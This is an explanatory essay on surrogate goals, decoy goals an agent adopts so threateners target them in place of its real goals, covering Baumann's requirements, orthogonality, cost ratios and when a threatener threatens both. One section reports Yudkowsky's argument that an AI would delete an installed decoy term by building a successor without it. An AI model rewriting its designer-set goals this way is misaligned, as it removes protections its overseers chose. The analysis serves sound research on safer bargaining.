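# Keeping surrogate goals independent of original goals, and why threats against both remain possible

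## Threats, surrogate goals and the problem of a threat against both

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that anyone threatening it will target that goal instead of its original goals. Violating the surrogate goal should do no harm, so that if the agent refuses a demand and the other side carries out its threat, the result is something the agent has come to hate but that hurts nobody. Baumann named the idea and set out the conditions it has to meet in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He mainly had advanced AI systems in mind. They may one day control resources that others want to extort, and designers can choose their goals, which is hard to do for humans.

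Baumann calls the target Alice and the threatener Bob. Alice faces the threats and adopts the surrogate goal. The original goal is whatever she, or the person she acts for, cared about before that. Once Alice has both goals, Bob can make an original threat, a surrogate threat, or a combined threat against both at once, and the combined threat is the one that causes problems.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

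A person makes a threat when he says he will harm someone unless she meets a demand, and he would otherwise have no interest in causing that harm. A rival who was going to cut his prices anyway is not making a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example in which Bob says he will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Alice's business unless she leaves the local market. If she leaves, Bob gets what he wanted and keeps his $100. If she refuses and he runs the advertisements, he loses $100, her business suffers, and he still doesn't have the market to himself.

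Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, counts carrying out threats as an inefficiency, like war, because doing harm takes resources from the threatener and may lead to retaliation or legal action. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon for three reasons why rational parties still fight: they may be unable to commit credibly to a peaceful settlement, they may have private information about their chances and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

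Private information causes problems with threats too. Bob doesn't know how much Alice minds the advertisements, Alice doesn't know whether Bob is bluffing, and both gain by looking tougher than they are, so one of them will sometimes guess wrong. Commitments can also lead to a threat being carried out. A threat moves Alice only if she believes Bob would go through with it, which gives Bob a reason to bind himself in advance and Alice a similar reason to bind herself to refuse. Clifton compares races to commit with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. In his payoffs, a driver who holds course while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash. DiGiovanni's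 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes an equivalent case in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either has had time to check what the other has done.

Clifton also retells an argument by Robert Powell that resembles the idea behind surrogate goals. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting gives them *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* on average. If both trust a simulator that gets *p* right, they can let a simulated war settle who takes the territory, without becoming more generous or agreeing on what would be fair. Their expected shares are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each saves *c*. DiGiovanni classes both simulated wars and surrogate goals as *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how parties bargain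 that leave nobody worse off, however they would have bargained originally.

### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Write *U* for her utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. Bob can extort her by saying that he will kill her unless she pays. To guard against this, Alice decides to care strongly about one more thing, namely that there should never be a sphere of platinum with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Call the new term *V*. In the simplest reading it is a large negative number if such a sphere exists and zero if not. Her new utility function is

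*U′* = *U* + *V*

If *V* has enough weight, Bob can pressure Alice as much by threatening to make the sphere as by threatening to kill her. The hope is that he will threaten to make the sphere instead. If she then refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a metal sphere and Alice stays alive.

Baumann says explicitly that this solves only part of the problem. Alice may still pay, because the sphere would be horrendous under her new goal, and ideally she pays exactly as often as she would have paid to save her life. She therefore still loses resources to extortion, and a malicious Bob can use them to become more powerful. Other defences against extortion have to address this, and Baumann sees no obstacle to combining them with a surrogate goal.

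He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the division. Suppose meeting Bob's demand would lower Alice's utility by 10 and her death would lower it by 1,000. She gives in nine times out of ten and refuses the other time, because she has misjudged Bob or committed beforehand to refusing. Bob carries out half of the threats she refuses. Each threat then lowers her expected utility by 0.9 × 10 = 9 through concessions and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 through harm, a total of 59. Now suppose Bob threatens the sphere instead and Alice responds as before. She still loses 9 through concessions. The expected loss of 50 from carried-out threats remains under *U′*, which is why she behaves the same way, but it disappears under *U*, which measures what she originally cared about.

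A person would find it hard to adopt a surrogate goal on purpose. Baumann wonders in a footnote whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might count as surrogate goals for the success of a country or religion, though he calls this debatable and says it is presumably not a conscious choice. Adopting a surrogate goal is less strange for software. Alice might send an AI agent to do business for her and tell it to treat Bob burning $100 and Bob spending $100 on advertisements against her as equally bad. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example of burning money as a surrogate.

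### What the surrogate goal has to satisfy

Baumann sets four requirements for a change of this kind between two parties.

*Non-interference* means that the surrogate goal should not distract Alice when nobody is threatening her. Changing your goals is normally a bad idea by the standard of your current goals, because you will then pursue the wrong thing. Baumann suggests picking something so rare that it never comes up, and making it rarer still if necessary by specifying a temperature or a complicated shape. He thinks a *dormant* surrogate goal is more elegant. With this kind of goal, Alice disvalues the sphere only if someone makes it as the result of a threat, and is indifferent to any sphere that comes about in another way. She then needs a reliable way to recognise threats, and in particular to tell them from mutually beneficial trade offers, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

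*Orthogonality* means that the ways of violating the surrogate goal should not also violate the original one. Baumann gives preventing murder as an example of a surrogate goal that fails this test. If Bob threatens to kill Alice, carrying out the threat would violate both that goal and her original goal of surviving. The sphere seems orthogonal, though it takes careful thought to tell whether a candidate really is.

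*Credibility* matters because Bob acts on what he believes about Alice, whether or not it is true. If she has really changed but he thinks she is pretending, he threatens her life. She still values her life, since *U* is still part of *U′*, so in Baumann's view she is no worse off than if she had never changed. If she is only pretending and he believes her, he threatens the sphere and probably gets nothing. But he may see through the pretence and threaten her life instead. Once Alice truly hates the sphere, she has a strong reason to hide it, because disclosing it invites threats. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. Baumann hopes that AI systems could avoid this difficulty, either because Bob could check by running a faithful simulation of the other party, or because the designer built in the surrogate goal from the start.

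*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) points out that credibility and non-interference are also in tension. We mostly learn what others value by watching what they do. We can tell that an agent wants to live if it repeatedly avoids death, but a surrogate goal that never interferes with anything gives us no evidence that the agent has it. Alice could demonstrate her surrogate goal by spending some resources on preventing spheres, but this would waste those resources. Alternatively, she could find a way to make her goals directly visible.

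*Threatener-neutrality* requires the change to leave threats against Alice about as attractive as before. Baumann calls a change *threatener-friendly* if it makes them more attractive and *threatener-hostile* if it makes them less so. A threatener-hostile change makes threateners worse off, so they may want to punish Alice to discourage others from doing the same. That punishment would harm her original goal, which is all she cares about while deciding whether to change. A threatener-friendly change avoids this punishment but encourages extortion.

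The sphere shows how hard it is to judge neutrality. Baumann notes that threatening to cast platinum is legal, unlike making a death threat, which makes the sphere more attractive to Bob. But a solid sphere of that size weighs nearly 900 kilograms, so few people could afford to carry out the threat. Advances in mining could make platinum cheap, and heavy demand elsewhere could make it even more expensive. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal. He suggests that Alice might need a rule that picks a different surrogate for each environment. This is hard to reconcile with orthogonality, because the surrogate must be about as easy for Bob to attack as the original goal without sharing any means of attack with it.

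### Where the idea came from, and whether an agent would keep it

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked. Baumann, who credits a conversation with Oesterheld, published the first post on the subject in 2017. The post was entered in the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for new work on making AI systems pursue the goals we want. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) lists it among five runners-up that received $2,000 each, out of more than 40 entries.

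Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently and rejected it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, discusses outcomes worse than the quick death of everyone. An AI system that contained an exact description of human values would also implicitly describe the worst possible violation of them. An extortionist could exploit that description, or a cosmic ray could flip the sign of the utility function and make the system maximise what it should minimise. A seemingly obvious patch is to add a term under which the worst possible outcome is a piece of paper bearing a particular meaningless string of characters. (Yudkowsky calls the true values *V* and the decoy *W*, which differs from Baumann's notation.) The extortionist would then threaten to write the string, and the system with the flipped sign would fill the universe with scraps of paper, which is no worse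 than filling it with paperclips.

Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail because the system would not want to keep it. The system would realise that the only reason anyone has to produce such a paper is that its own utility function singles the paper out, so the obvious way to prevent the paper is to build a successor without the decoy term. Alice is in the same position, since Bob would never cast the sphere if she didn't mind it. Baumann adds that she might also adopt a further surrogate goal to protect herself from threats about spheres.

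He replies that Alice can fix her new values in place by committing never to change them again, for instance by caring about keeping them for their own sake. He doubts that the problem is insurmountable, but he admits that he doesn't know how to implement such a commitment and that a flat ban on changing one's utility function would also block changes made for good reasons. He has a second answer for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which choose the best policy for responding to whatever they might observe instead of the best act at each moment. If the best policy by the standard of *U* is to take threats about spheres seriously, such an agent does so without modifying its goals, so it has no modification to undo.

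In the comments under *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* on Baumann's website, one reader objected that an agent barred from editing the goal might still change its decision theory to resist extortion, or even end its own existence if it expected enough spheres. A reply suggested that threateners might punish an agent for dropping its surrogate goal, in which case the agent might prefer to keep the goal.

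Yudkowsky's own fix is to choose an event that sometimes happens without any threat, and to weight it so that the system makes only a small effort to prevent it. Deleting the term would then mean allowing events that the system dislikes and can easily prevent. This conflicts with Baumann's advice on non-interference, which was to choose something that practically never happens. A dormant surrogate may avoid this conflict if it works as a switch that changes Alice's goals only when a threat arrives. Until then she has only her original goals, and Baumann sees no reason for her to remove the switch. If she instead has a standing dislike of spheres made under threat, Yudkowsky's objection applies in full, because threats are the only source of them. Either way, the objection matters most for agents that can rewrite themselves or design their successors. Unless such an agent reasons updatelessly,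 Baumann's answer depends on its commitment to keep the new values, and he leaves open how to build that commitment.

### When Bob threatens both

Suppose Alice has met all of these requirements and keeps her surrogate goal. Bob may still threaten her life. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if an agent cares equally about both goals, the threatener is indifferent between them and might target the original one. Alice can address this by caring slightly more about the surrogate, which DiGiovanni includes in the definition. If the two threats are equally difficult for Bob and he has to choose one, he should then threaten the sphere.

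Baumann observes that even when the goals are orthogonal, Bob might threaten death and the sphere together, and that Alice caring more about the surrogate goal does not necessarily prevent this. Bob might, for example, want his threat to be as big as possible to force Alice to give in. Orthogonality only rules out a single act that violates both goals, so Bob can still plan two acts.

If Bob carries out a threat against both Alice's life and the sphere, Alice dies, and her surrogate goal has not protected her. Using the invented figures above, let *q* be the share of Bob's threats that include her life, and assume she responds to those threats as she does to the others. Measured by what she originally cared about, her average loss per threat is 9 + 50*q*. This is 9 when *q* is zero, 19 when *q* is one fifth, and 59 when *q* is one, which is the same loss she faced before she adopted the surrogate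 goal.

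## Choosing a surrogate goal that a threat to the original goal does not also hit

Bob can threaten both goals with the least effort when a single act violates both, as killing Alice does in Baumann's example, where the surrogate goal is "prevent murder".

### Why "prevent murder" leaves Alice worse off

This surrogate does more damage than one that Bob ignores. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, gives a rule for when a target should give in. Let *R* be Alice's loss from meeting the demand, *T* the harm to her if Bob carries out his threat, and *P* the probability that he does so if she refuses. Alice should give in when *R* is less than *P* × *T*, which is the *leverage* of the threat.

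Suppose again, with invented figures, that Alice's death counts for 1,000 and that Bob carries out half of the threats she refuses. A death threat then has a leverage of 500, so she refuses a demand if meeting it would mean a loss of 700. Now she adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate goal, also with a weight of 1,000. Her own murder then counts for 2,000, the leverage of the same threat rises to 1,000, and she gives in to the demand. By her original goal, she has accepted a loss of 700 to avoid an expected loss of 500, so she is 200 worse off than if she had refused.

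She is less likely to die from any one threat, since she refuses fewer of them. But she had already weighed that risk when she preferred to refuse, and Bob now has a reason to threaten her more often and to demand more. If he demands more than 1,000, or if either misjudges the other, she refuses and he may kill her, as he could before.

Giving the surrogate more weight doesn't help. Suppose Alice gives "prevent murder" a weight of 5,000 to encourage Bob to violate it by killing a stranger instead of her. Killing a stranger then counts for 5,000, but killing Alice violates both goals, so it counts for 6,000 and takes Bob about the same effort. However large the weight, he gains another 1,000 by choosing her. Even if the surrogate did deflect him, he could still murder someone, whereas violating a surrogate goal should hurt nobody.

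### What "orthogonal" could mean

Baumann says the surrogate goal should be as orthogonal as possible to the original goal, so that threats against the two are hard to combine, but he doesn't formally define orthogonality. In geometry, two lines are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. For goals, orthogonality could concern how Alice scores outcomes, what Bob's actions do, or what he gives up by taking them.

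Alice's scores add up separately if her utility is *U* + *V* and the sphere is equally bad whether she is alive or dead. "Prevent murder" also meets this condition, because *V* can subtract 1,000 for each murder. The condition concerns only her preferences, so one act by Bob could still harm both goals. It does affect what he gains from threatening both, because the two harms add up. In a reply to a comment on his website, Baumann considers letting the surrogate replace what Alice originally disvalued. A death threat would then have no leverage, and Bob would gain nothing by adding one to a threat about spheres. Baumann's hunch is that keeping both goals is safer, for instance because Alice would still respond properly to someone who threatened her original goal by mistake, but he sees arguments on both sides.

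Orthogonality could also mean that no single act violates both goals. This reading fits Baumann's example best. It excludes "prevent murder" and allows the sphere, since casting platinum kills nobody. But Bob may be able to use the same preparations to violate both goals. If he has already paid people to find Alice and surround her house, anything else he wants to do there takes little extra effort.

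The most demanding reading is that violating both goals costs Bob as much as the two separate violations added together. Only this condition ensures that he saves nothing by combining the threats. Suppose each violation costs him 100 on its own, and Alice disvalues her death at 1,000 and a violation of the surrogate goal at 1,100. The surrogate's figure is slightly higher so that Bob prefers to threaten it. Threatening the surrogate alone gives him 11 units of disvalue per unit of cost. If violating both goals costs 200, the combined threat gives him only 2,100 ÷ 200 = 10.5. Whatever the figures, when both the harms and the costs add up, the rate for the combined threat is a weighted average of the two separate rates, so it can't exceed the higher one. If violating both costs only 120, the rate is 17.5, and Bob gets more disvalue per unit of cost by threatening Alice's life as well. Even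 when the costs add up, he may have other reasons to threaten both goals, such as wanting to make the largest threat he can.

### Measuring the discount

A designer can test a candidate surrogate by dividing the cost of violating both goals by the sum of the two separate costs:

*r* = *C*(both) ÷ [*C*(original) + *C*(surrogate)]

A ratio of 1 means that Bob saves nothing by violating both goals together. If the separate costs are equal, a ratio of 0.5 means that violating both goals costs him the same as violating one. The ratio can't fall below 0.5, because violating both goals costs at least as much as violating the more expensive one.

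The costs should cover everything Bob expects to bear, including punishment. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, uses *vulnerability* as a general measure of how exposed a goal is to threats. He says it could reflect how much the target cares, how costly the threat is to carry out, and how much third parties would punish the threatener.

The ratio determines how much extra weight Alice must give the surrogate, and a small amount is enough only if the ratio is close to 1. Assume that the separate costs are equal, that her death counts for 1,000, and that Bob chooses the threat that does the most harm per unit of cost. If the surrogate has a weight of 1,100, he does better with the combined threat when the ratio is below about 0.95. A weight of 2,000 lowers that threshold to 0.75. At a ratio of 0.6, the surrogate needs a weight of more than 5,000, over five times that of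 her death. At 0.5 no weight is enough, which is why she couldn't rescue "prevent murder" by caring about it more. Large weights also encourage extortion, because they give Bob more leverage when he threatens the surrogate alone.

### Candidates compared

The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that each violation on its own lowers Bob's payoff by 100, and they leave out the small loss from contacting Alice, which he incurs once whatever he threatens.

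| What Alice adopts as her surrogate goal | Does one act violate both goals? | Cost of violating both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing murder | Yes, killing Alice | 100 | 0.5 |
| Not being shot with a toy gun during an ambush | No, but one ambush serves for both | 120 | 0.6 |
| Preventing the platinum sphere | No | 200 | 1 |
| Preventing Bob from burning his own money | No | 200 | 1 |
| The same, when Bob needs that money to repay Alice | Yes, burning the money | 100 | 0.5 |

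The sphere does well because Bob can't use the platinum to kill Alice, and killing her gets him no closer to a sphere. But the ratio is less informative when the two costs are far apart, as they are in reality. Suppose a sphere costs 10,000 and a murder costs 100. Even if Bob could add the murder for free, the ratio would be 10,000 ÷ 10,100, or 0.99. In such cases, Alice should ask what Bob would pay to add her murder to a sphere he already plans to make. If the answer is much less than 100, the goals are not independent in the way she needs.

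Money burning, the surrogate that Oesterheld and colleagues use, also has a ratio of 1. Once Bob has burned $100, he can't spend it on advertisements against Alice, so doing both costs him $200. This depends on a narrow definition of money burning. Under the instructions for detecting these threats, a threat counts only if Bob would literally burn his own banknotes. If wasteful spending also counted, $100 of attack advertisements might violate both goals. If burning anyone's money counted, Bob could violate both by setting fire to Alice's shop with cash inside.

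A ratio above 1 would be better still, because combining the threats would then take Bob more resources than making the two separately. One of Baumann's more speculative ideas might have this effect, although he proposes it for another reason. Alice would pick an outcome that is close to ideal by her original goals and adopt the surrogate goal of preventing it. If Bob carried out a threat against the surrogate goal, he would then benefit her by her original goals. He could not easily give her an ideal life and also kill her, unless he did one after the other. But Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle. Alice would also work against her own interests when nobody was threatening her, unless the surrogate goal became active only after someone made a threat.

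### Where apparent independence breaks down

Two separate acts can share most of their cost. Suppose robbers regularly stop a merchant caravan, and the merchants commit to treating a shot from a toy gun as seriously as a bullet. Firing a toy gun doesn't fire a real one, so no single act violates both goals. But the robbers have to track the caravan, gather enough men and block the road whichever gun they use. If this costs 80 and shooting with either gun costs another 20, each threat costs 100 on its own, but robbers who have already set up the ambush to threaten with toy guns can add the threat of real bullets for only 20 more.

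The robbers may want real guns anyway. Baumann points out that acts often have side effects that a surrogate lacks. A punch in the face can knock you out and stop you from fighting back, whereas a light tap on the chest can't, even if you hate the tap more. He thinks it would be hard to simulate such effects credibly. Similarly, a toy gun can't stop a guard who resists the way a real gun can. If the robbers carry real guns to deal with the guards, it takes almost no extra effort to threaten the merchants with them too.

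Money burning can also fail if Alice has a claim on the money. Suppose Bob owes her $100, has only $100, and burns it. He has violated her surrogate goal, and she has also lost her repayment. The same problem arises if she owns shares in his company or he owes her wages.

In a sample scenario from Oesterheld and colleagues, an airline wants Miami International Airport to reduce its landing fees by $30,000. It can threaten to cancel a route, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million a year, or it can threaten to burn $100,000 of its own funds. If the airline is solvent, burning the money does the airport no harm. If it is close to bankruptcy and behind on its landing fees, some of the money it burns would otherwise have gone to the airport. Whether the surrogate goal of preventing the money from being burned is independent of the airport's original goal can therefore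 depend on who makes the threat.

### Matching the original goal without sharing its costs

Alice needs a surrogate goal that is independent of her original goal, but for the surrogate to be threatener-neutral, it also has to stay about as easy to threaten as the original. If it becomes harder to threaten, Bob goes back to threatening her life. If it becomes easier, he gains bargaining power, whereas DiGiovanni says a main attraction of safe Pareto improvements is that they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power.

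Baumann's model of private information gives an idea of how much a poor match hurts Alice. Bob knows how much he would gain or lose by carrying out a threat against each goal, but Alice doesn't. He threatens whichever goal suits him better. She can make the surrogate more attractive to him by an average amount *μ*, but this improves his bargaining position, so she concedes more. In Baumann's example, Bob's two payoffs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Baumann's formulas imply that Alice deflects 50% of threats when *μ* is 0, 76% when it is 1 and 92% when it is 2. Her expected bargaining loss is about 3.6 times as large when *μ* is 2 as when it is 0.

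Alice would do much better if the two payoffs were strongly correlated. Baumann doesn't calculate this case, but his example extends to it easily. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference between the payoffs falls from about 1.41 to 0.45, so Alice could deflect the same share of threats with a little under a third of the bargaining loss. However, the model leaves out the danger of making the goals similar, because Bob can threaten only one of them.

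The easiest way to ensure that whatever makes one threat harder or easier does the same to the other is to have both depend on the same preparations. The danger is that this also makes the threats easier to combine. Bad weather, a better road or more guards would make an ambush easier or harder whether the robbers used the toy gun or the real one, but they need to set up only one ambush to use both.

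Alice can sometimes avoid this by choosing a surrogate that uses up its own share of the same resource. Suppose Bob needs ten litres of petrol to burn down her warehouse, and her surrogate goal is to stop him burning ten litres in an empty field. If the price of petrol doubles, both acts become more expensive, but he still needs twenty litres to do both because he can't reuse what he has burned. By contrast, he can use the same ambush, map of her house or reputation for violence against both goals. A surrogate goal of stopping Bob from burning money works like the petrol example, and it covers anything he would have to buy.

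Punishment is harder to match this way. The law could remove the sphere threat's legal advantage over a death threat by giving every extortionist the same prison sentence, whatever he threatens. But if Bob would serve only one sentence for a combined threat, he could threaten Alice's life as well without risking more prison time. So the penalty for threatening both would have to be roughly the sum of the two separate penalties.

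### A surrogate goal function

Baumann proposes a *surrogate goal function*, a rule that picks a surrogate for each environment so that the change stays threatener-neutral. If platinum became cheap, for example, the function might replace the sphere with a larger one or with an object made of a scarcer metal. Baumann does not construct such a function.

One of the prompts that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote for their money-burning experiments instructs a language model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user. How bad the burning is therefore depends on how much harm the same money could have done. If attack advertisements become more effective, the agent automatically treats burning $1,000 as worse. The surrogate goal stays the same, and only its weight changes with the environment.

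This works best when Bob stands to lose only money. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a $50,000 assassin to explain surrogate goals to the model that generates their scenarios, and they ask it to assume that the threatener has no other downside to worry about, such as prison. Most people who hire assassins do risk prison, so Bob would lose much less by burning $50,000. Alice would have to put a dollar value on that risk and require Bob to burn more. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention that a threat may involve a third party whom a simple surrogate threat would not. In that case it isn't obvious what would count as an equivalent surrogate.

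A function that only preserved neutrality could still pick a surrogate that shares its costs with the original goal. Alice would also have to check the cost ratio in each environment and, for instance, stop using money burning when Bob owed her money. Much of what she needs to know is about Bob, who knows it better than she does. Baumann thinks threateners might conceivably tell their future targets how best to set up a surrogate goal, presumably in return for making it slightly favorable to threateners. But Bob would have a reason to exaggerate how much a surrogate threat costs him, so Alice would need a way to check his claims.

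Bob also has to know what Alice's surrogate goal is. Baumann raises this problem for a related idea, the *indirect surrogate goal*, where Alice cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. If threateners don't know what that surrogate is, they can't threaten it, so they might threaten her original goal instead. A complicated surrogate goal function has the same problem if Bob can't work out what it assigns to his situation.

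Other people's goals also complicate the choice. Suppose Alice has three relatives who also don't want her to die, and all four adopt different, unrelated surrogates. Bob can pressure the whole family by threatening to kill Alice, but a threat against one surrogate affects only one of them. If each violation costs him 100, violating all four surrogates would cost him 400, so he may prefer to threaten Alice's life. The family would do better to share a surrogate. People whose goals overlap only partly have a reason not to share one, because they would lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else.

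Baumann therefore wants a mapping from original goals to surrogate goals that preserves the distances between goals, so that agents with similar original goals end up with similar surrogates. He sees no clear way to get everyone to use the same mapping. The choice of surrogate is arbitrary, and agents who can't communicate would need an obvious option to converge on. Some agents might also prefer to depart from the mapping, choosing a rare surrogate in the hope of attracting fewer threats, or a common one if the other agents who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

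## Predicting when a threatener will threaten both goals

A well-chosen surrogate goal makes it no easier for Bob to violate both goals together than separately, but he may have other reasons to threaten both. To see those reasons clearly, suppose that violating both together is exactly as hard for Bob as violating each separately, and that he knows how much Alice cares about each. A real threatener may doubt that she cares about the sphere at all, which gives him a further reason to threaten her life, but Bob may threaten both even without that doubt. Baumann warns that Bob may want to make the biggest threat he can even if Alice cares more about the surrogate goal, but he doesn't say when.

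### A model with full information

A small model with invented figures helps to identify them. Alice's death would lower her utility by 100, and the sphere would lower it by 120. The sphere is a binary surrogate, so a second or larger sphere would not lower her utility further. Killing her would lower Bob's utility by 30, and casting the sphere would lower it by 25. He carries out half of the threats she refuses, and she knows this. The size of a demand is the amount by which meeting it would lower her utility.

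| What Bob threatens | Disvalue to Alice | Cost to Bob of carrying it out | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| The sphere | 120 | 25 | 60 |
| Both | 220 | 55 | 110 |

If Bob demands less than 50, either threat alone would work, and he prefers to threaten the sphere because he would lose less if something went wrong. If he demands between 50 and 60, a death threat alone would fail, but a threat against the sphere would still work. In both cases he threatens only the sphere, which is the purpose of the surrogate goal. If he demands between 60 and 110, Alice would give in only if he threatened both goals, so he threatens both. Above 110, no threat would work.

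Whether Bob makes a demand between 60 and 110 depends on what he wants. He may want one particular thing, such as for Alice to leave the local market. If leaving would lower her utility by 40, threatening the sphere is enough, and he gains nothing by also threatening her life. If he wants as much money as possible, he can raise his demand until it almost equals his leverage. He then asks for nearly 110 instead of nearly 60, which requires both threats. Baumann's remark about making the threat as big as possible fits this second kind of threatener.

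Giving the surrogate goal more weight shifts the range in which Bob needs both threats but doesn't narrow it. With a weight of 200, the threat to the sphere has a leverage of 100 and the combined threat has a leverage of 150, so the range runs from 100 to 150. It is still 50 wide because the death threat adds 50 regardless of the surrogate's weight. The extra weight protects Alice only if Bob never demands more than 100. Even then, she now gives in to threats against the sphere for any demand up to 100, whereas before she had a surrogate goal she would have refused anything above 50.

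In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann remarks that without private information a surrogate goal would require only an infinitesimal concession in vulnerability to threats. This holds in the model as long as Bob has to choose one goal. If the two violations require the same resources from him, a weight of 100.01 is enough to make him prefer the sphere. The remark doesn't cover the case where Bob can threaten both goals.

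The combined threat also leaves Alice worse off than she was without a surrogate goal, for much the same reason as "prevent murder" did. Bob can now get a concession of 80 from her, which he couldn't before. Measured by her original goal, she gives up 80 to avoid an expected loss of 50.

Nobody dies in this model as long as information is complete, because Bob only makes demands that he knows Alice will meet. The model predicts which threat he makes. This matters because real threats sometimes go wrong, and what happens to Alice then depends on what Bob threatened.

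### Why the extra cost restrains Bob so little

The sphere gives Bob the most harm per unit of cost, at 120 ÷ 25 = 4.8 units of disvalue, compared with 4 for the combined threat and 3.3 for Alice's death alone. If he had a fixed budget for carrying out threats, he would threaten only the sphere. But he incurs the cost of 25 for the sphere, or 55 for both, only if Alice refuses and he carries out the threat. If he expects her to give in, adding her life to the threat appears to add no cost.

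In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) makes the general point by comparing threats with promises. A promise burdens the person who makes it when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to hand over the excess, but a threat that is larger than necessary is usually just superfluous. Schelling gives the example of threatening to blow up both parties with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough. If the other person complies, the threatener loses nothing by having threatened too much.

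He gives three reasons why a threatener might still hold back. One is that the threatener may have to equip himself before he can make the threat. If he has to show the weapon to be believed, and tear gas is cheaper than a grenade, he does better with tear gas. Suppose killing Alice costs Bob 30, and 10 of that goes on preparations she has to see before she takes him seriously. He then pays the 10 even if she gives in at once. If he demands 40, that money is wasted, because threatening the sphere would have been enough, but it is worth spending if it lets him raise his demand from 60 to 110.

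Threats can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their size. The target may not hear the threat, may already have committed herself, or may turn out to be someone whom no threat would move. Schelling works out what follows in a simple game. The target gets 0 if she complies, 1 if she refuses and escapes punishment, and −*h* if she refuses and suffers it. The threatener gets 1 if she complies, 0 if she refuses and he lets it go, and −*c* if he punishes her. He announces that he will punish a refusal with probability *x*. She complies if

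*x* > 1 ÷ (1 + *h*)

If *f* is the probability that the threat fails whatever he does, he can expect

1 − *f* − *f* × *x* × *c*

This falls as *x* rises, so he should choose the smallest *x* that still makes her comply. Schelling adds that making a punishment less likely is largely equivalent to making it smaller. The best threat is therefore just big enough to make her comply.

In Bob's case, the argument is reassuring only for small demands. Suppose Alice refuses one threat in ten regardless of its size, and Bob carries out half of the threats she refuses. On average, he then loses 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 with the sphere threat and 2.75 with the combined threat. If he wants something worth 40 to Alice, he loses 1.5 less by leaving her life out of the threat. But if he wants as much as he can get, and what she gives up is worth the same to him as to her, he expects about 0.9 × 110 − 2.75 = 96 from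 the combined threat and about 0.9 × 60 − 1.25 = 53 from the sphere threat. Alice would have to refuse more than 77% of threats regardless of their size before he preferred to threaten the sphere alone.

Schelling's result also depends on a threat's chance of failure being unrelated to its size. If Bob knows only roughly how much a concession would hurt Alice, a bigger threat is more likely to be big enough, so he has a reason to threaten both goals even when threatening the sphere alone would probably have worked. Schelling makes the same point about burglars, who differ in how easily a given risk of arrest deters them.

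His third reason for restraint is that a threatener may carry out the threat by accident, even though the target has complied or was about to. Bob is unlikely to cast a platinum sphere by mistake, but men he sends to Alice's house with guns might well shoot her, and then he gets nothing. A one-in-twenty chance of this lowers what he can expect from a demand of 110 by about 7, counting the lost payment and the cost of the killing. That is reason enough to leave her life out of a threat that would work without it, but it doesn't outweigh the 50 he gains by threatening both.

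Schelling's equivalence between smaller threats and less probable ones means that Bob needn't always add the whole death threat. Suppose he wants a concession that would leave Alice worse off by 70. The sphere gives him a leverage of 60, so he is short by 10. He could announce that if he carries out his threat, he will cast the sphere and also roll a die that gives Alice slightly more than one chance in five of being killed. This raises his leverage to just above 0.5 × (120 + 0.2 × 100) = 70. Near the bottom of the range, Bob therefore adds only a small risk to Alice's life if he can divide the threat and wants to limit the damage if it fails. He has to add some risk because the surrogate goal is binary, so he can't threaten a slightly larger sphere instead.

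### When a larger threat is less believable

So far Alice has assumed that Bob is equally likely to carry out every threat. This is doubtful, because once she has refused, carrying out the threat gets him nothing and costs him 55 instead of 25. Schelling writes that a threat must be credible to work and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would cost the threatener. Ellsberg (1968) likewise says in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, that threats are inherently implausible because they are costly or irrational to carry out.

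Suppose Alice thinks Bob would carry out the sphere threat half the time but the combined threat only a quarter of the time. The combined threat's leverage is then 220 ÷ 4 = 55, less than the 60 he gets from the sphere alone. He does better by leaving her life out, even if he wants as much as possible. The two threats are equally strong when she puts the probability of the combined one at about 27%, so adding her life backfires only if it lowers her estimate by nearly half.

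*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a post on Baumann's website, gives rough conditions under which extortion works well, including that the threatener stands to gain much more than he could lose and that the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts him. The combined threat does slightly worse on both counts. Bob could gain 60 and lose 25 with the sphere threat alone, a ratio of 2.4, while with both threats he could gain 110 and lose 55, a ratio of 2. The harm to Alice for each unit of harm to Bob falls from 4.8 to 4. These modest declines don't by themselves suggest that her belief would fall by half. For that, killing would have to be far more serious for Bob than casting platinum, for example because it carries a long prison sentence that the figure of 30 doesn't include.

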